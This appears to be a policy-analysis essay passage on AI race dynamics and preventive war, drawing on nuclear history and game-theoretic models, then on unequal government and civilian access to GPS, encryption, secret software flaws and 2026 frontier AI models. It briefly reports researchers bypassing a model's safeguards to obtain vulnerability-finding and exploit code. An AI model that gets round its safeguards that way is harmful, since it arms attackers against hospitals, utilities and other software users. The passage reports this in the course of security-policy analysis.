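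The more hopeful part of the argument, that states don't start programmes their rivals can see, requires a believable threat of attack. Israel could make such a threat against Iraq or Syria, but few states can make one against a large nuclear power, which may then invest openly. American AI companies, for example, announce their biggest data centres in press releases.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

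Nuclear history offers the best record of what states do when a rival is about to gain a powerful technology. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks between 1941 and about 2012 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars that had other causes. Fuhrmann also lists attacks that governments seriously considered but did not carry out. The table gives the main cases and adds the strikes of 2025.

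| Date | Possible attacker | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Britain and its allies | Heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway | Repeated raids delayed production |
| Early 1960s | United States | China, before its first test | President Kennedy considered an attack, but none followed |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | China, which already had the bomb | Soviet leaders considered an attack, but none followed |
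| 1981 | Israel | Iraq's Osiraq reactor | Israel destroyed it |
| 1982–87 | India | Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta | India approved one strike and called it off at the last minute |
| 1994 | United States | North Korea | A diplomatic deal ended the crisis for a time |
| 2007 | Israel | Syria's al Kibar reactor | Israel badly damaged it before it began operating |
| 2025 | Israel and the United States | Iran's enrichment plants and other sites | Heavy damage and a disputed delay |

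In 2010 Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps published a statistical study of attacks that governments made or considered between 1941 and 2000. Their main findings were that the potential attacker had usually fought the target before and that the target was usually highly authoritarian. According to Fuhrmann, feasibility also mattered. Iraq and Syria each depended on a single reactor, which a few aircraft could destroy, while Iran had at least six important sites. The United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because it thought the military consequences would be too severe.

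Between 1945 and 1949 the United States had perhaps the clearest motive of all to attack, but it did not. Its leaders knew that their nuclear monopoly would eventually end, so under the condition the United States was the declining state. Some Americans called for a preventive war, but the country had only about 13 bombs in 1947, and Soviet troops might have overrun Western Europe in response. In mid-1949 American intelligence still thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, so losing the monopoly seemed less urgent than it was.

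President Dwight Eisenhower did not attack either, but he returned to the idea in 1953, in a letter that Powell quotes. He believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union but worried that the cost of deterring it indefinitely might lead to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell treats the cost of deterrence as a separate cause of war. A state that spends heavily on deterrence every year could save that money by going to war to remove the threat, and the saving may look larger than the cost of fighting.

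The Soviet Union came closer to attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River in March. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet strike on the sites. American officials made clear that they would disapprove. The Soviet and Chinese premiers met in September, and border talks began in October. The diplomat's question may have been partly a bluff to get China to negotiate. China had few ways to deliver its bombs, but it had a huge army and a long border with the Soviet Union, and a strike could have started a war with no obvious end.

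Israel's two raids had different results. After the 1981 raid, Iraq began a larger secret programme to enrich uranium. The attack destroyed a reactor that was open to inspection and probably pushed Iraq's efforts out of the inspectors' sight. Syria bulldozed its damaged reactor and is not known to have started again. Israel had asked the United States to bomb the Syrian reactor, but President George W. Bush refused. According to Fuhrmann, Bush thought the mission would be easy but the political reaction would be severe.

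In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites and military commanders, and the United States then bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, although it was enriching uranium far beyond what a power station needs. The attack resembles the kind Debs and Monteiro describe, because the purpose of Iran's programme was unclear.

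A leaked early American assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon's public estimate in July was one to two years. The strikes wrecked much of the equipment, but Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. The first strikes did not settle the dispute, and American forces struck Iran again in early 2026.

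Israel and the United States struck countries that had no nuclear weapons and could not do them comparable harm. A Chinese attack on American data centres, or an American attack on Chinese ones, would be closer to the Soviet case of 1969 and harder to carry out than the raid on Osiraq. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. On this record, such an attack is unlikely, though nobody has yet faced a technology that threatened to make a large nuclear arsenal useless.

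### Models of a race for AI

Burdette and Demelash (2025), researchers at RAND, reach a similar conclusion in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They consider three scenarios involving AGI and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from getting one.

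The condition helps to explain why, since a leader whose rival is catching up is a declining state. If the rival's chance of winning is 0.2 now (p) and will be 0.4 once it has its own AGI (q), then with r at 0.9, r × q − p is 0.16, far above the 0.02 that an attack requires. The leader may also have less to fear from retaliation. An important counterexample is that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons, although a few dozen bombs gave it much less of an advantage than a monopoly on AGI might.

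The risk also depends on what leaders believe. In discussing a later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the newsletter Import AI argues that people who advise governments could make war more likely by informing leaders about AI, because leaders who don't expect the technology to transform the balance of power have little reason to attack over it.

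Others think the danger is greater than RAND's researchers do. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's article to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war, mainly from the commitment problem. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) explains why a rival that would not choose all-out war might still attack. It might think that a limited attack with cyber, conventional or even small nuclear weapons would stay limited, and prefer that risk to permanent insecurity. The two sides disagree mainly about how decisive AI will be and whether a limited attack on a nuclear power can stay limited.

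Researchers have also modelled why states would race towards a technology they think could destroy them. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies two players who each decide when to deploy AGI. The first to succeed takes nearly everything, and a disaster hurts both equally, whoever causes it. Tan finds a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which both players rush to deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

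As an invented example, suppose success is worth 100 to the player who deploys first and nothing to the other, and deployment has a 30% chance of causing a disaster in which each would lose 500. Going first is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 500 = −80, and going second is worth −150. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, but each would rather go first than second, by a margin of 70. The margin would still be 70 if each stood to lose 5,000. A worse disaster does not slow the race, because a player suffers the same loss whether it goes first or second.

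This result depends on winner-takes-all payoffs. If the winner had to give the loser half the prize, going first would have no advantage. Tan proposes sharing the prize in this way and making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage. The result also depends on each player expecting the other to deploy soon. If one player's restraint makes the other more likely to hold back, the risk of disaster again affects the decision to deploy.

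A common danger seems more likely to restrain states before a race than during one. That is roughly the difference between Tan's model and an earlier one in RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. As Tan describes the RAND model, both players can still decide whether to race, and cooperation can last if the expected harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that shared dangers could create the conditions for cooperation.

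Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, examine when a state would choose to pause. They consider how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad a loss of control would be, and how uncertain everyone is about whether superintelligence is possible. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Four outcomes are possible:

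- If both states fear losing control enough, both pause.
- If they fear it less and are nearly level, both race.
- In some intermediate cases, each pauses only if it trusts the other to.
- In others, the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

A winner-takes-all prize makes racing more attractive here too. Pausing becomes stable at a lower level of danger if the loser keeps some of the benefits. Moderate uncertainty also makes a pause more stable, because neither side can be sure a sprint would succeed. Two of the paper's writers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe, so they have a stake in showing that a pause is realistic. The paper shows that a pause can be in a state's interest, but whether it is depends on how leaders judge the danger, and that judgement is an input to the model.

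*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the most recent of these works, has no formal model but lists three dangers: losing the race, starting a war, and losing control of the AI. Rendall and his co-authors add that governments can count missiles but not AI capabilities, so each side may overestimate its chances, a complication the simple condition assumes away. One side might also enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks. Both could then expect to win, and the declining state might fight even if it were not desperate. They think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that American racing could provoke it to do so.

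### Whether a clear lead could keep the peace

Some people think the dangerous time is the uncertain period before anyone is clearly ahead. In RAND's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between states more stable. A rival that plainly can't win has little reason to fight, and a leader that feels secure can be careful. Roussel and colleagues found that near-equals are the most tempted to race, which gives this view some support.

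The attack condition also supports this, up to a point. If the leader's current chance of winning is 0.65, its future chance has to exceed 0.74 before the rival gains by attacking. If the current chance is above 0.7, no further rise can justify an attack, because fighting is worth less than 1 to the rival and the leader can offer the rival everything for one year, which is worth 1 even if the rival gets nothing afterwards.

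This helps a state that already has a clear lead. A state that starts at 0.4 still has to get to 0.7, and doing so quickly means making the kind of large jump that provokes an attack. It could try to make the jump before its rival notices, but a rival that expects this may attack on suspicion.

The lead may also prove less decisive than either side expects. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon argues in the same collection that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures protecting nuclear forces. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. If they are right, q rises only a little and a rival has no strong reason to attack, but the leader also gains much less from its lead. Anyone who expects AI to give its first owner control of the world should also expect rivals to take great risks to prevent it.

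### Sharing, secrecy and restraint

A rising state can lower the risk of attack by giving up some of its future strength. Fearon notes that European powers once had a similar practice, called "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let the others gain some too. This reduced their reason to attack it. In the numerical example, a state that would otherwise reach q = 0.6 could share enough technology to stop at 0.45, and its rival would no longer have a reason to fight.

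Sharing also creates a commitment problem, because the recipient can use what it gets to demand more. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for further concessions, and war followed. Powell shows that war need not follow if each concession is small. With d = 0.2, a single transfer would have to change the recipient's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain. Sharing a technology in stages is therefore safer than sharing it all at once.

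Hosted access to a model does little to reassure a rival, because the leader could withdraw it after becoming much stronger. Giving the rival chips or model weights to keep would reassure it more, but would also give up more of the leader's advantage.

Denial instead keeps q high by holding the rival back. But export controls take effect publicly and over years, so they resemble the four small steps more than the single jump. They become more dangerous if AI progress suddenly accelerates while they are in force. Secrecy can prevent an attack only if the rival suspects nothing, which is hard to count on when companies advertise their ambitions. A state can also protect its AI industry, as Frelinger and Mueller recommend. If that raised its present chance of withstanding a war from 0.4 to 0.55, an attack would be worthwhile only if q exceeded 0.63.

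A leading state that wants to keep its technology to itself can try to convince rivals that it won't use the technology against them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this. It could make public promises that would be embarrassing to break, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI models follow, or require special approval for certain military uses. More speculative options would make it physically difficult for the United States to threaten another country's survival.

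Patell and Guest give two reasons a rival might doubt signals of restraint. The consequences of breaking a promise may look trivial next to the gains from dominating the world, so an aggressive government could make the promise and break it later. A sincere government may also be replaced, or change its mind once it has the power. They think a rival would be hard to reassure if it were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage.

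Real rivals are less certain. They may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use that advantage to destroy them. Suppose a rival thinks q will be 0.8 if all three are true and 0.4 otherwise. If it treats the three as independent and gives each a 50% chance, the chance that all three are true is 12.5% and the average q is 0.45, just under Fearon's threshold of 0.467. If it raises any two to 60%, the average becomes 0.472 and attacking becomes the better choice. Powell's threshold leaves far more room for reassurance, because the rival would attack only if it put the chance that all three are true above about 81%.

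## What happens when armed forces and civilians have unequal access

A government can reserve the best version of a technology for its armed forces, keeping it from its own citizens as well as from rivals. The usual reason is that a rival can buy whatever civilians can buy. The United States has tried this with satellite navigation, encryption and knowledge of software flaws. But with frontier AI, private companies have the best models first, and the Pentagon has to buy them.

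### A deliberate error in GPS

The American military owns the Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites, which broadcast the time. A receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive, which gives its distance from each satellite, and works out its position from four of these distances. The satellites sent an encrypted signal for the armed forces and an open one for everyone else. Early tests showed that the open signal was much more accurate than its designers had expected, so in 1990 the Pentagon began adding an error to it, mainly by making the satellites' clocks slightly wrong. The signals travel about 30 metres in a tenth of a microsecond, so tiny clock errors were enough to limit civilian receivers to an accuracy of about 100 metres.

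Users could remove the error because every receiver in an area got the same one. Suppose a station at a precisely surveyed spot is 20,000,000 metres from a satellite but measures 20,000,060. The station broadcasts the 60-metre difference, and a nearby ship subtracts it from its own measurement. By the late 1990s the US Coast Guard ran a network of these stations that gave ships their position to within 10 metres, despite the error that another part of the government had added. A foreign army could have set up its own stations to make the same correction.

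The error was also a nuisance to American troops. In the Gulf War of 1991 they had too few military receivers, so the Pentagon bought thousands of civilian ones and turned the error off.

President Bill Clinton ended the deliberate degradation of the civilian GPS signal in May 2000, and civilian accuracy improved about tenfold overnight. By then the armed forces had shown that they could block the signal in a limited area, such as a war zone, without degrading it for everyone else. They also kept the encrypted signal, which is harder to jam or fake. They lost little from the change, because the users they most wanted to hinder could already correct the error.

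### Weak encryption for foreigners

In the 1990s American companies could sell strong encryption at home but usually had to weaken it for export. Web browsers for foreign customers used secret keys of 40 bits, while the domestic versions used 128. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number, so a 128-bit key has 2^88 times as many. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit key in eight days with about 120 ordinary workstations.

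U.S. export controls did not keep strong encryption from foreigners for long, because other countries had their own good mathematicians and companies. The controls also reduced protection for some Americans, who used the weaker export version because it was easier to get. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, recounts how federal investigators pursued Phil Zimmermann over the spread of his email encryption program. The government moved most commercial encryption to Commerce Department licensing in 1996 and dropped most of the limits in 2000.

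Software continued to support the weak versions after the policy ended. In 2015 researchers found that an attacker could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys, even though both sides supported strong ones. About a third of secure websites still accepted the weak keys, including some belonging to the American government. Breaking one cost around $100 in rented computing power. It is unclear whether criminals or spies ever used the method, but ordinary people remained exposed to it for 15 years after the rule that caused it ended.

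### Keeping a software flaw secret

A company can fix a flaw in its software only if it knows the flaw exists. A government agency that finds one can tell the company, or keep quiet and use the flaw to break into an adversary's computers. If it keeps quiet, hospitals and banks in its own country that use the software remain vulnerable to anyone else who finds the flaw.

The American government decides whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules it published in 2017. An agency that finds a new flaw reports it to a board drawn from the intelligence agencies and departments such as Defense, Commerce and Homeland Security. The board considers how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it is for spying. Members vote if they can't agree, and an agency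 that objects can appeal to more senior officials. Each year the board reviews the flaws it has kept secret. Some flaws never reach the board, such as those a foreign partner shared on condition of secrecy.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign networks and protects American ones, said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws it had reviewed in products made or used in the United States. It did not say how long it had used those flaws before disclosing them.

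The NSA kept secret a flaw in the way Windows computers share files, and reportedly used it for more than five years through a tool called EternalBlue. After learning that someone had stolen the tool, the agency warned Microsoft, which issued a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April. In May a program called WannaCry, which the United States blames on North Korea, used it to lock the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The English health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments as a result. In June the Russian military used the same tool in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by the White House's estimate.

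Microsoft released a fix two months before WannaCry struck, so slow updating caused much of the harm. But users would have had years to install the fix if the NSA had reported the flaw WannaCry exploited as soon as it found it.

### How often others find the same flaw

Keeping a software flaw secret is safer if nobody else is likely to find it. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) examined more than 200 flaws that a private group had kept secret and written attack tools for. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, and in a typical year outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of them. Also in 2017, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, phones and other software, and estimated that two or more people independently find 15% to 20% of flaws within a year.

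Both estimates have weaknesses. RAND could count only flaws that became public, so it missed any that another government had found and also kept secret. The flaws it studied came from a single source and may have been unusually hard to find. The higher estimate comes largely from popular products that many researchers search with similar tools, which makes duplicates more likely.

The difference is large for a flaw that an agency keeps for years. If the yearly chance of rediscovery is a constant ρ, the chance that someone else finds the flaw within t years is 1 − (1 − ρ)^t.

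| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 6% | 16% | 25% |
| 15% (low end of the other estimate) | 15% | 39% | 56% |
| 20% (high end) | 20% | 49% | 67% |
| 44% (ten times as much searching as in RAND's case) | 44% | 83% | 95% |

The last row is a rough guess at the effect of AI. In Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), several organisations using its Mythos Preview model said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. If outsiders' searches speed up as much, and rediscovery rises in proportion, an agency that keeps a flaw secret for a year has only slightly better than even odds that nobody else will find it.

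Rediscovery could rise even faster, because people running similar models on the same code will tend to find the same flaws. In June 2026 Anthropic tested several weaker models, including a Chinese one, on a set of flaws that its strongest public model had identified, and many of them found the same ones. AI also makes each secret flaw less valuable to a spy agency, because the agency can replace it more easily. Both effects favour disclosure. An agency would still want to keep a rare flaw that gave access to an important target, but it should expect to lose that flaw much sooner than the NSA lost EternalBlue.

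### The Pentagon as a customer

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the Pentagon used versions with fewer restrictions. The contract terms allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

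In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that existing laws were written without anticipating the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either treat Claude as a danger to national security by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or treat Claude as essential by invoking the Defense Production Act to make the company supply it without the limits.

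Anthropic refused, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the Pentagon's reasons came mainly from a memorandum by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research. Michael wrote that Anthropic could alter the model's weights and safeguards. After an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, Michael also feared that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

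Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think-tank close to the administration. Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure whether their tools will work. That is a reasonable worry about any supplier, but it is a stronger reason to choose another one than to treat Anthropic as a potential saboteur. The Pentagon was free to switch, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so.

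Two courts, applying different laws, have disagreed. On 27 August the California court held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude so that it would not perform tasks the contract allowed.

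The majority read the law as covering any such change, whatever the company's motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that it covered only deception and sabotage. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's terms or be named a threat. Her worry applies to nearly every AI company, because they also update their models and limit their use.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018. Meanwhile, the government kept seeking Anthropic's technology. The California court found that officials were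 discussing using the company's newest model in sensitive work, which suggests that the Pentagon could not easily do without it.

### Models that only their makers have used

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them. *Under the Radar*, which like Thayer's statement comes from the America First Policy Institute, estimates that in early 2026 these internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. Companies need some of that time to train a model to refuse harmful requests and to make it cheaper to run. OpenAI, for example, announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later.

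During those months a company's staff may have better hacking tools than the NSA. The institute worries that a spy could steal such a model, or an employee could misuse it, before the government knew it existed. It proposes that companies report their internal models regularly, or give agencies access as soon as a model beats the company's previous best. Reporting would be less intrusive and would still give the government advance notice. Immediate access would lengthen the time the NSA had the model and civilian defenders did not.

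### From Mythos Preview to an unpublished framework

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos Preview to the public because the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and health care.

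President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the same day. It directed agencies to develop secret tests of AI models' hacking abilities, which the director of the NSA would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it, and the government would help choose those partners. The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. It stated that the section on new models did not authorise compulsory licensing.

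On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. It released Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, to selected Glasswing partners. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. The law firm HSF Kramer calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier AI model.

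Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the method more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to models and safeguards, and computing power for testing. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

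In late June, OpenAI also released its GPT-5.6 models at first only to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). The executive order had called for an early-access framework by 1 August. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, reported on 13 October that the administration had still not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether participating companies could share models with other governments.

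### The case for the government's actions

The America First Policy Institute gives the fullest defence of the June measures. Officials feared that Chinese or Russian military intelligence could use the models, and seeing them early lets the government strengthen its own networks before attackers have the same tools. Officials lifted the controls within three weeks, which also suggests that they were responding to a particular problem. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his department had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5.

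Critics answer that the order kept nothing from anyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including several older ones, could reproduce the one working demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic wanted the order lifted, but it named the models, so other researchers can check the claim. The article in Foreign Policy In Focus adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout. In a British government test, GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, though only in one attempt out of ten.

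The directive's procedure drew as much criticism as its substance. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) questions whether export law applied, because a foreigner who uses a model on an American server never receives the software. He proposes that Congress create a review agency with emergency powers and protection from political and commercial pressure. He argues that the agency should apply the same process to every developer, and that Anthropic's claims deserve no special trust.

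A government that learns of a possible bypass three days after a release can't immediately tell how serious it is, so a short pause is defensible. The pause would have been easier to defend if the government had stated its evidence, set an end date and let vetted defenders keep their access.

It is also unclear how voluntary the framework is. The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* reports that Michael has threatened to use export controls against companies that don't work with the government. The events of June give those companies reason to take the threat seriously.

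### Effects on stability

Vulnerable civilian systems make a crisis more dangerous. A rival that can't defeat American forces may still be able to shut down power stations or hospitals, and it has a reason to do so early, before the flaws it relies on are fixed. American leaders who know this have a reason to attack the rival's hackers first. Protecting civilian networks well reduces both incentives, much as hardened silos reduced the incentive to strike missiles first.

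Restricting defenders' tools helps attackers if they can get equal ones elsewhere. The best open-weight models were already only four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. An attacker needs only one way in and can use any model that finds it. A hospital that waits for official approval to use newer tools may be defending itself with last year's. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think-tank RUSI, also warns that attention to frontier models can distract organisations from basic protection, such as secure logins and defences against fraudulent emails.

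A rival also can't tell whether the NSA is using 30 days of early access to find and report flaws in American hospital software, for example, or to find flaws in Chinese power stations and keep them secret. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic engineers help the NSA use Mythos against adversaries. Even purely defensive work can alarm a rival, because each fix may close a route into American networks its spies were counting on. A rival about to lose many of those routes at once is in the position of Fearon's declining state, though losing them would usually do it far less harm than a war.

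The United States could make its intentions clearer by publishing how many software flaws early access uncovers and how many of them it reports to the developers. Fixes to widely used software such as Linux or Firefox also protect Chinese users, and a rival could check those fixes itself instead of relying on a promise.

Unequal access also concentrates power at home. If officials have a model without limits on surveillance, and journalists, courts and opposition parties have only restricted ones, abuse becomes harder to detect. The Congressional Research Service warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that an agency that collects details of many models and software flaws becomes a target for thieves. EternalBlue, an exploit stolen from the US National Security Agency, was used in the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack.

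RUSI contrasts the secret American threshold with European Union law, which states publicly when regulators may demand access to a model. It also fears that companies negotiating alone will give in to the government one by one. The opposite danger is that a few company executives decide what an elected government's armed forces may do. Contract terms approved by Congress and applied equally to every supplier would reduce both dangers. They would also give rivals more reason to trust American restraint, because courts and legislators could enforce it.

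### A head start or a long exclusion

The harm from unequal access depends largely on whether civilians need the withheld technology to protect themselves. The deliberate error in civilian GPS signals inconvenienced sailors and surveyors and cost them money, and the military's encrypted signal still takes nothing away from civilians. Weak encryption and software flaws kept secret, however, left people open to attack. Withholding an AI model that finds such flaws would also leave people open to attack, which is why Anthropic gave its model to defenders first.

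Defenders need time more than they need better ways to find flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws in open-source software to the volunteers and companies that maintain it, who had fixed 75. Some of the remaining reports were recent, and Anthropic thought it had missed some fixes, but several maintainers had asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up. A public release in April would have exposed the same flaws to attackers before most were fixed.

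However, the benefit of waiting shrinks. Suppose makers with access to the model fix 30% of their remaining flaws each month, and makers without it fix none. If a share s of all flaws is in software whose makers have access, the share still unfixed after t months is s × 0.7^t + (1 − s).

| Share of flaws whose makers have access | Open after 1 month | Open after 6 months | Open after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
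| 60% | 82% | 47% | 41% |
| 90% | 73% | 21% | 11% |

With these invented numbers, six more months of exclusion reduces the share of open flaws from 47% to 41%, while admitting more makers at the start would have reduced it to 21%. The calculation overstates the harm of exclusion because makers without the model still find and fix some flaws, but it also understates the harm because users take time to install fixes.

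A head start also lasts only until attackers get comparable models. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. After that, withholding the model would mostly hurt defenders. Anthropic has since widened access, opening its strongest models in October to qualifying security professionals through three levels of vetting.

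Excluding civilians for longer is easier to justify where defences take a long time to build or update. This is true of defences against biological weapons, and of factories and water plants whose machines run for decades without updates. Longer exclusion is also easier to justify for abilities that defenders don't need, but a developer can't always tell these apart from the ones they do. For example, attackers could use the ability to run a cyberattack from start to finish without human help, but security testers also use it to find out whether a network would survive a real attack.

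By this reasoning, the government's 30 days of early access do little harm if the NSA immediately reports the flaws it finds to the software's makers, who can then start fixing them before anyone else has the model. If the NSA keeps them secret, civilian defenders start a month late, which gives attackers who already have a comparable model an extra month to exploit the flaws.
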